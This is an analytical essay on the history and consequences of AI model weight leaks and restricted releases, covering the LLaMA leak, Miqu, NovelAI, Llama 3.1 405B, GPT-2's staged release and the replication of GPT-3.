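Many people expected the leak to do real harm. Willison listed spam, automated romance scams, hate speech, fake news and radicalisation among the likely misuses. According to CyberScoop, people could easily use LLaMA to produce spam and disinformation, but more specialised misuse would take some technical skill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more about undiscovered abilities and wrote that each widely distributed model gave people another chance to find a dangerous one.

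Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical. Models only slightly weaker than LLaMA, such as EleutherAI's GPT-J, had been public for years, and they knew of no documented malicious use of them except in a research study. They thought lies were already so cheap to produce that making them cheaper would help propagandists little. They also thought the hard part for spammers was finding the few people who would fall for the scam. They later conceded that a paper they had cited for this argument did not match research on how scammers in Nigeria work. An update to their article also mentioned criminals who were trying out ChatGPT for writing malware.

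They did, however, say in advance that if reports of malicious use remained absent over the next few months, people should reconsider how dangerous such models were.

The documented cases of misuse from those months are minor compared with the predictions. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, used the 13-billion-parameter model to build a Discord chatbot called BasedGPT, and users got it to produce hate speech. The chatbot was not very capable, and when Vice asked it who had won the Second World War, it replied "40,579,371". Ortega said he a legitimate download was the source of the weights, so this case may not have resulted from the leak. Other people used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with their matches, which is deceptive but much less serious than the widespread fraud that had been predicted.

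Later threat reports describe more serious operations, but they involve models other than LLaMA. OpenAI regularly reports on people it has banned for misusing its models. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for what seemed to be another developer's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that a group of Chinese-language accounts had used ChatGPT to work on phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords), which they wanted to automate with the Chinese model DeepSeek.

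OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports the most relevant case. A ChatGPT user had described a large Chinese campaign to silence critics at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to OpenAI, the campaign used AI models that its operators ran themselves, "especially Chinese ones". People had feared this kind of use when LLaMA leaked. But much better models were available to download by 2026, so the campaign is poor evidence of harm from the 2023 leak.

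Closed models haven't prevented such campaigns either. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation, probably from China, whose members wrote social media posts with ChatGPT itself. OpenAI does not allow access from China, but the members got around the block with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI could at least see what they were doing and ban them.

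Misuse of later Llama models is also weak evidence of harm from the leak. Meta let anyone download new versions from July 2023, so any harm done with them results from Meta's decision to release them openly. Whatever harm the leak did probably came mostly in the few months before better open models appeared, after which people had little reason to keep using the original LLaMA. In 2026, Willison was running Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter open model, on a laptop.

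The list of incidents may also be short because misuse was hard to detect. A person running LLaMA at home sends nothing to Meta, and the text doesn't show which model wrote it. OpenAI learned of the Chinese campaign only because someone involved also used ChatGPT. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that such discoveries would become rarer as attackers moved to models on their own machines.

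Narayanan and Kapoor argued that large-scale malicious use would be hard to hide, because software that detects AI-written text can find a trend across many messages even though it makes many mistakes on single ones. I find this fairly convincing for mass spam or propaganda, which email providers and social networks would have noticed even if they couldn't name the model. It is much less convincing for a few carefully written fraudulent letters. The evidence therefore suggests that the leak did not cause large-scale misuse, but it doesn't show whether LLaMA helped some criminals in smaller ways.

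### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They called the leak regrettable but predictable, and said that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand and done little to stop the model from helping with crimes. For example, LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

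The senators acknowledged that having the full weights let outside researchers do things they could not do with a closed model, and that people had misused ChatGPT as well. But they thought a company could respond more effectively to misuse of a centralised model. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API or in a restricted environment on its own computers. They also asked what Meta had done to track the model's use in fraud and spam on its own platforms. As the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, Meta could look for such misuse where few others could.

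VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told Meta staff that the company remained committed to an "open science-based approach". This matched what Meta had said since March, when Fortune (2023) reported that the company would not give up its open research practices because of the leak. About a week after the letter, news emerged that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use.

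Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, free of charge and open to businesses as well as researchers. Users had to accept an acceptable use policy, but Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) noted that this could be hard to enforce once people had the model. Taylor's *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually…* (2023) reported that Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, thought the models were not very intelligent and the hype was ahead of the technology. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week.

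Llama 2 was a new model, and Meta could have kept it on its own servers. Instead, Meta released the weights openly less than five months after the leak, which suggests that it did not think the misuse of such models was very dangerous, or that it thought the benefits were worth the risk. It also had business reasons. The senators pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. So although Meta said it restricted the first LLaMA partly to prevent misuse, the restriction may never have been very important to it.

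### Whether a stricter gate would have held

One reading of the LLaMA case is that gating can't protect a file that thousands of people may download. The other is that the gate failed because Meta barely enforced it. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office about the letter, the senators took the second view, saying that the company's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal.

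According to Presser, a download link that Meta had issued to one person worked for a stranger, and Meta closed it only after Presser had publicized it. Meta could have tied each link to the recipient's account and made it expire after one download. It could also have hidden a different mark in each copy of the weights, so that a leaker could not avoid identification just by deleting a link.

Those measures might have delayed the leak but would not have removed the underlying problem. In the earlier example with 3,000 recipients, cutting each person's chance of leaking from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would still leave a 26% chance that someone leaks the weights. Also cutting the number of recipients to 100 would lower that chance to 1%, but Meta would then have turned away most of the researchers it wanted to help.

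Letting researchers use LLaMA only on Meta's servers would have been safer but would have ruled out some kinds of research. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that researchers need the weights to study, for example, whether a language model builds an internal model of the world, and to answer some questions about bias and safety.

Even if Meta's restrictions had held, the public might soon have had access to comparable models. By early June 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body backed by the UAE government, had released Falcon, an open model with 40 billion parameters. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that Falcon was even better than LLaMA, and that language models would have spread much the same way if Meta had never released LLaMA.

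If Manning is right, secure access controls would have gained about three months. The delay might have been somewhat longer, since LLaMA probably encouraged other developers to release their own models. One of them, the company Together, was already copying LLaMA's training dataset for its open RedPajama project, and it could do that from Meta's published description without any leaked weights.

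## Other leaks of model weights, and the models that have not leaked

Meta had sent LLaMA to so many people that a leak was likely. Weights held by far fewer people have also leaked. An intruder took NovelAI's image model in 2022, an employee of a Mistral customer posted one of the company's language models in 2024, and a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked the day before Meta published it. The weights of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have leaked.

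### NovelAI: an intrusion

The American company Anlatan runs NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and anime-style pictures. Its image model was a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on pictures from an anime website. Anlatan launched the image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, it announced that someone had broken into its GitHub repository and that its source code had leaked.

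The weights had leaked too. On 12 November, Anlatan complained to Google about an online notebook that distributed leaked NovelAI checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. A user copied the complaint into a Hugging Face post, *anything-v3.0 DMCA*. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* lists a notice from NovelAI ten days later. On 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository with download links, along with 23 copies of it. This was the second time Anlatan had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code". The repository's name suggests that it offered a version for graphics cards with little memory.

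Eight weeks after the break-in, Anlatan was still trying to get copies of the model deleted. It could ask websites to remove them, but it could not ask the people who had already downloaded the model. The company survived the leak and was still selling subscriptions in 2025.

This case is better evidence about security than about misuse. Anlatan had restricted the model in order to sell it, and complained of piracy in its notice to GitHub. Paying customers could already make pornographic drawings with the service, and anyone could download Stable Diffusion and fine-tune it.

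### Miqu: a customer's employee

Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of some of its models and sells access to others. Around 28 January 2024, someone with the username Miqu Dev posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that users suspected a connection to Mistral because the model used Mistral's prompt format. Some guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

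Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked Miqu, an old Mistral model. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 so it could quickly start working with a few customers. It finished the main part of training on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so Miqu was about four months old when it leaked.

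Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand a takedown. In the thread that followed, titled *Might consider attribution*, one user asked Mensch to release "the whole thing" now that the model was out. Another was furious that people were celebrating the theft of an early-access model.

The leaked file was quantised, so its weights were less precise than the originals. A programmer soon converted it back to a format that is easier to fine-tune, but this could not restore the lost precision. Mistral's original weights apparently did not leak.

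The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published openly, in most early tests by users. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 scored higher than Miqu. But anyone who wanted to misuse a language model could already download Mixtral, so the leak probably added little risk. The early coverage was about Miqu's test scores, not about any harm.

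Mensch also said that the leaked copy had a watermark. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. Mensch did not say how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it had led the company to the employee.

Quantisation can erase a simple watermark. For example, a developer might mark a copy by adding 0.01 to certain weights. With a step size of 0.1, an original weight of 0.234 and its marked version, 0.244, are both stored as 2, so the mark is lost. One user in the thread wondered whether the leaker had quantised the model for this reason, but another replied that Mistral had given its partners an already quantised version. In that case, Mistral could have added the mark after rounding, for example by raising some of the whole numbers by one.

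### Llama 3.1 405B: an early copy

The evidence for the third leak, of Llama 3.1 405B, is weaker. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter from 23 July 2024, reported that the model had allegedly leaked through Hugging Face and 4chan the day before. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024), a repost of an article from an AI community, described a BitTorrent download of about 764 GB and said the Hugging Face copy had disappeared. A search found no statement from Meta about the leak.

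The size of the download fits the model. At 16 bits each, 405 billion weights take up 810 GB. The newsletter gave the size as almost 820 GB, or 764 GB in binary units, where each unit is 1,024 of the next smaller one. This makes the leak plausible, though someone could have made a fake file of the right size.

It is unclear who leaked the weights. According to the Wallstreetcn article, the model's benchmark results had also appeared early, in a GitHub repository belonging to Microsoft's cloud service Azure. DailyAI's *Meta releases Llama 3.1 models, sticks with open strategy* lists Azure among several cloud services that offered the new models. These companies may have needed copies in advance to prepare for the launch, but that doesn't show that one of them was the source of the leak.

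The leak barely changed who could use the model. Meta released it openly on 23 July, the date that The Decoder's *Meta launches largest Llama model complete with weights* had reported beforehand. Wallstreetcn's article gave a download speed of about 14 megabytes per second. At that speed the file would take some 16 hours, so some people who started downloading the leaked copy may have finished after the official release. Few of them could have run the model anyway, because it needs expensive hardware.

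### What the developers could still control

After a leak, a developer still has its copyright and licence. These matter to a company that wants to build a product on the model, because the developer can find and sue it, but they matter much less to an anonymous user. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that licence breaches are hard to track once people can download a model freely, and that someone planning serious harm will not care about breaching a licence.

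Even well-meaning users often ignore a licence. Meta (2024) required people to share their contact details and accept its terms to download Llama 3.1 from its official page. The new terms let developers use the model's outputs to improve other models, which the old terms had banned. Willison welcomed the change but noted that researchers had mostly been ignoring the ban.

All three developers also kept control of their later models. That control probably mattered more to Mistral than anything it could have done about Miqu, which it already regarded as old. In his statement about the leak, Mensch promised better models and told readers to "stay tuned".

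### The prediction of frequent leaks

In the same 2023 paper, Seger and colleagues predicted that "we should expect model weight leaks to be frequent". They reasoned that a model's weights usually fit in less than 256 GB and that people can share such files easily and untraceably, and they gave LLaMA as an example. They did not say how many leaks would count as frequent, so the prediction is hard to score.

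Miqu and, reportedly, Llama 3.1 405B have leaked since then. I would not call two well-known leaks in about three years "frequent", although leaks of obscure models may have gone unnoticed.

Seger and colleagues were right that the files are easy to share. The LLaMA file was three times the size they mentioned, and people still passed it around. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the open release of Llama 3.1, he also argued that models "that fit on a thumb drive" are relatively easy to steal. He had an interest in saying so, because it makes keeping models closed look futile. But some of the leaks could be traced. Mistral knew that Miqu had come from a customer's employee, and the LLaMA torrent contained the leaker's download link.

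Leaks may have been rarer than predicted partly because developers changed how they release models. Meta moved to open releases with Llama 2, which left little to leak except early copies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models to themselves. Few important models are now released as LLaMA was, to thousands of outsiders who are not allowed to share the weights.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

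A brief search of news and web pages in December 2026 found no public leak of the weights of a leading OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. The search could have missed a minor incident, but such a leak would have been major news.

Several incidents that people have called leaks did not involve weights. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes how Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, but they did not obtain its weights.

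The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, a smaller developer, and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. Mistral said its core systems were unaffected. Stolen code and data can help a rival build a model, but the rival would still have to pay to train it.

A count of public leaks also leaves out secret theft. We know about Miqu because someone posted it. A government that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret, both to hide its methods and to stop the developer from fixing the vulnerability it had used. The developer might never notice, since copying a file leaves the original in place. If it did notice, it might tell the authorities but not the public.

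The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that no theft has happened. If outsiders learned of only one secret theft in ten, and three had happened, the chance that they had heard of none would be $0.9^3$, or about 73%. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can estimate the real rate well.

Recent security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic give some reason for concern. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, sets out five levels of protection for weights. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that both companies were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews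 Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3.

Criminals are also the most likely thieves to publish a stolen model or threaten to, as hackers did with Mistral's code. If the companies can keep out criminals but not governments, we would expect no public leaks whether or not a government had stolen a model.

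### Many recipients or the developer's own servers

Even a short list of recipients can include many people. Mistral gave Miqu to only a few customers, but each was an organisation with its own staff. In the earlier example, each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights. At that rate, the chance of a leak is 1% if ten customers each let one person handle the file, and 39% if each lets 50 people handle it. The developer chooses the customers but usually not their employees, and it can't check how well each customer protects its computers.

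A developer that keeps its weights in-house avoids the risks of sharing them with approved outsiders, but its own staff and systems can still fail. Anlatan had not shared its image model with outsiders, yet the model leaked within days of launch. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford much better security than Anlatan, a small subscription service, but they also attract much more capable attackers.

A developer that holds the only copies of the weights can also make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Its servers need to send out text and pictures, which are small compared with the weights. At a billion bits per second, a thief could copy an 820 GB model in under two hours. At a million bits per second, the same theft would take 76 days, giving the developer far longer to notice it. An employee could get around the limit by plugging a hard drive into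 the right machine, so the developer also has to control who can enter the building.

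## GPT-2 and GPT-3: language models held back in 2019 and 2020

OpenAI held back GPT-2 and GPT-3 in different ways. It published GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019, and from 2020 it let people use GPT-3 only through its own service. Neither model is known to have leaked, but two students released their own replica of the largest GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it. No one offered outsiders the weights of a model the size of GPT-3 until two years after its release, and that model was probably worse than GPT-3.

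### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages and announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, alongside a technical paper. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released only a version about 8% as large. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, post abuse and fakes on social media, and automate spam and phishing.

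The full GPT-2 model was impressive for its time but unreliable. OpenAI wrote that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half of the samples were reasonable on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it settled on a staged release.

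| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI said about the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The larger versions were too open to misuse |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Readers found it only slightly more credible than the August model |

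(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later restated them.)

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models privately with partners who worked on AI and security. By August, four research institutions were studying the full model, and there is no sign that any of them leaked it. Meta's later experience with LLaMA suggests that sharing the model with so few partners helped prevent a leak. A staged release can fail if the weights leak early. According to Solaiman, Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

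### How two students rebuilt the largest model

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling. In August, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. *OpenGPT-2* explains how they did it.

Gokaslan and Cohen first needed training data. OpenAI had not released its own, but it had said that it collected pages from links that Reddit users had posted and other users had voted up. Gokaslan and Cohen collected links from Reddit in the same way. They removed Wikipedia, because several standard tests draw on it, and kept only English text. They also deleted near-duplicates and documents shorter than 128 tokens. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and they tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers without success.

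They adapted the training code from Grover, a similar model that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built to study fake news. Most of Grover's settings worked without much change. OpenAI's small release also helped because it included the tool that splits text into tokens.

Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing power through a research programme. That sum was far more than XavierXiao needed to reproduce DreamBooth and far less than Meta needed to train LLaMA.

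The students compared their model with GPT-2 by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position $i$, then the perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. OpenAI's full model scored 18.34 on one collection of Wikipedia articles, where the previous record was 39.14. Gokaslan and Cohen reported scores similar to OpenAI's on most of the collections they tested.

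A language model with good perplexity can still produce a poor argument. The students asked their model to continue a rant against recycling. The continuation opened with complaints about the time and money that recycling takes, but it moved on to concerns about plastic in the oceans and ended by inviting readers to join a recycling network, so a propagandist could not have used it.

Gokaslan and colleagues said they published the model because many other people could do the same work, so keeping it private would protect nobody for long. They also thought that large language models were the best tools for recognising text written by such models, so defenders needed them.

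AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the students' success as proof that a skilled bad actor could have built GPT-2 before defenders were ready. That is true, but a criminal would have needed $50,000 or a generous sponsor, and by late August could download OpenAI's half-sized model for free. The students' version probably added little to the harm anyone could do.

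Other groups had replicated GPT-2 earlier. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken to more than five of them, yet nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and the developers of Grover had deliberately held back their larger models, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs had released only a small version of its own. The full model stayed out of public hands for six months partly because several capable groups chose to cooperate. That ended when a single group disagreed and released its own, much as a single recipient leaked LLaMA.

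### What researchers learned in nine months

OpenAI's partners used the delay to measure risks that people had mostly guessed at. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In one group, 72% judged the stories credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist presumably would, so the result does not apply to the model's average output.

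The Cornell researchers later asked people to score text from three sizes of GPT-2 for credibility, out of 10. OpenAI reported these results in November:

| Model | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The August model scored 0.65 points higher than the May model, while the November model scored only 0.19 points higher than the August model. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. This is a good example of how a staged release lets a company compare its next model with what people already have. But the scores describe finished text and do not show how many bad samples a user had to discard to get it, and a larger model could still save a spammer a lot of work.

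Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that such misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted to do it or would gain much from it.

Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. That sounds good until we consider how much ordinary text a website would have to check. If a share $r$ of all posts comes from a machine, and the detector catches a share $d$ of those but also wrongly flags a share $f$ of human posts, then the chance that a flagged post really came from a machine is

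$$\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)f}.$$

Suppose a site has a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. If it caught 99.9% and wrongly flagged 0.1%, that share would rise to 91%. The 1% and the error rates on human posts are illustrative, but they show why OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Detectors at the time were accurate in the low to mid 90s of percent, and did worse if someone had fine-tuned the model.

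OpenAI also published its detector, which meant that people could use it to check whether their fake text would get past it.

### Three explanations for the lack of known misuse

In November, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code or instructions for doing this and no actual cases.

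OpenAI's caution may have prevented misuse. Until August, almost everyone outside OpenAI and its partners could use only a model less than a quarter of the full size, and OpenAI could have stopped releasing larger models if it had seen trouble at any stage. But its finding is weak evidence about the full model, because OpenAI published it in the same announcement that made that model public. Its best evidence about anything close to full size came from about two and a half months of people using the August model and the students' copy.

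The danger may also have been smaller than OpenAI feared. GPT-2 needed a person to sort through its output. When LLaMA leaked, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that even the better open models released in the years after GPT-2 had led to no documented misuse outside research. If the delay had prevented misuse in 2019, we would expect misuse to appear once the delay ended.

Or, as with LLaMA, people may have misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

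The second explanation seems most likely for large-scale misuse, though it doesn't rule out small frauds. The first is hardest to test, because nobody can observe what people would have done with the full model in February 2019.

Looking back on the episode, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director during the release, warned about using "imagined future risks" to justify policies in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor more systematically how AI spreads and affects society. Such monitoring would have made it easier to choose between the three explanations.

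### Whether the delay slowed the defenders

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected within weeks of the first announcement. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model but had not offered it to academics, and it had listed possible dangers without assessing them in detail. EFF argued that this prevented independent researchers from checking the dangers or working on remedies, while powerful organisations could still build the model themselves.

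EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". That term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and waits for a repair before telling the public. Fake news has no equivalent maker who could supply a repair, and in February OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. The staged release and research partnerships later answered part of this criticism, but the extra time did not make readers immune to fake news, as a repair would have.

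After publishing the students' copy of GPT-2, Cohen similarly argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

OpenAI's own results partly support this. OpenAI found that detectors were more accurate and robust when researchers trained them on text from larger models. But outsiders could get that text without the full model, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each model size for each generation method. They could not fine-tune the full model and check whether their detectors still worked, though OpenAI's partners at the University of Texas could.

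When a company chooses which researchers get early access to a model, those who depend on that access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggested that a neutral board should make this choice for staged releases.

VentureBeat reported that some people thought withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was not very useful for GPT-2, which others could easily replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

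That was close to OpenAI's defence. Clark said the AI community would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, someone had to create them. By November, other developers had released larger language models, so holding back the last version of GPT-2 can hardly have prevented anything. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give others "a test case of a full staged release process".

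The test of the norm had a mixed result, since several developers copied the approach but the students did not feel bound by it. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* studied these efforts through 42 interviews with AI researchers and found only minor successes and slow progress. Shevlane concludes that science is an insecure base for rules about who gets access to what, because researchers normally publish their software so that others can check and build on it. AI systems leave the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific results rather than as potentially dangerous machines.

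### GPT-3 behind OpenAI's service

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 that described the model's design and training settings, but unlike with GPT-2, it did not release the weights of any version. Later that year it began to offer GPT-3 through an API, an early case of structured access. Customers could eventually fine-tune the model through the API.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), it was ten times as large as any earlier language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, which uses all its weights for every word. Training it took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity.

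Many researchers still wanted the weights, for the same reasons that they later wanted LLaMA's. Their options improved slowly.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Who could get the weights | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone | Clearly worse |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers | Slightly worse on benchmarks, probably much worse overall |
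| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone | Probably much worse overall |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University) | August 2022 | 130 billion | Approved applicants | Probably better |

EleutherAI's volunteers set out to replicate GPT-3. A cloud company lent them processors, but training their best model took only about a sixth of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The model they released to the public was useful but not a replacement for GPT-3.

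Meta came closer with the models described in *OPT* (2022), which it built to match GPT-3. On 14 benchmarks, the largest model, OPT-175B, was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average. Meta published the code and a logbook of the training run, but gave OPT-175B's weights only to approved researchers, as it did with LLaMA's nine months later.

BLOOM was the first model of about GPT-3's size that anyone could download. BigScience, a collaboration of academic and industry researchers led by the company Hugging Face, trained it with computing time granted by French state agencies. Its training data covered many languages, so English benchmarks may understate its ability. Even allowing for that, it was very likely weaker than GPT-3, though it came out 26 months after the GPT-3 paper.

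At about 350 GB, BLOOM was also too large for an ordinary home computer, so a student with a laptop gained very little from its release.

### Cottier's study of how GPT-3-like models spread

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for the research group Rethink Priorities in 2022, examines this history through case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier used public sources and contacted about 30 experts, then estimated what each model cost, when its developers finished it and how it compared with GPT-3.

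To decide which models counted as "GPT-3-like", Cottier looked at the amount of arithmetic in their training. For a dense language model, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so it took about $3.15\times10^{23}$ operations. Cottier's threshold was $10^{23}$. A replication also had to use the same design as GPT-3 and score within 2% of it on the same benchmarks, a margin that Cottier calls somewhat arbitrary.

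The study gives two delays, both counted from the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind, Google's sister company, was the first to build a better model, Gopher, which it finished after seven months, in December 2020, but did not release. The first successful replication that outsiders could obtain was OPT-175B, after 23 months.

Even the longer figure may be too short. OPT-175B only just met the 2% test, and in January 2023 Cottier added a note that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. Cottier was also 90% confident that no model uncontroversially better than GPT-3 was freely downloadable in mid-November 2022. If we count the leaked LLaMA as the first such model, the delay was about 33 months.

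Computing power was the main obstacle, in Cottier's view, followed by skill. The estimates below include 90% ranges, which are often very wide.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trial runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
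| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The price fell mostly because of better hardware. Meta used A100 processors, which are up to six times as efficient as the older V100s that OpenAI used. Electricity use fell as well. *BLOOM* (2022) put it at 324 megawatt-hours for OPT, a quarter of the figure for GPT-3, and 433 for BLOOM, a third of it.

Skill and money can partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that with $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022, because they would have had to get almost everything right the first time. With $10 million, about four people with two years of combined experience could have managed it, since they could afford some failed attempts.

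OpenAI's published training settings saved a replicator perhaps 8% of the computing cost. A lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. These effects are small next to a delay of 23 months. Keeping the weights private mattered far more, because anyone with the weights could have skipped training altogether.

Selling access to GPT-3 let OpenAI keep the weights private, but it still showed other developers that such a model was worth building. Google and DeepMind already had the money, data and engineers to build one, but according to Cottier they had not realised how useful it would be. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up similar projects. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had kept quiet, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

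These figures call for some caution because Cottier studied only one family of models and acknowledges that many of the conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. Cottier also favours slowing the spread of advanced AI, though the raw dates don't depend on that view. The study left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part by then, but LLaMA leaked about three months after Cottier finished the work.

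### Why GPT-3 held out longer than GPT-2

GPT-3 took longer to copy than GPT-2 mostly because it cost more. Gokaslan and Cohen needed about $50,000 of computing to copy GPT-2, an amount a sponsor could easily give two students. Meta's attempt to match GPT-3 cost about 120 times as much, by Cottier's estimate, even though it came two years after GPT-3 and used better processors. Anyone who tried in 2020 would have paid more and would have had to split the model across many processors at once, which few engineers outside the large companies knew how to do.

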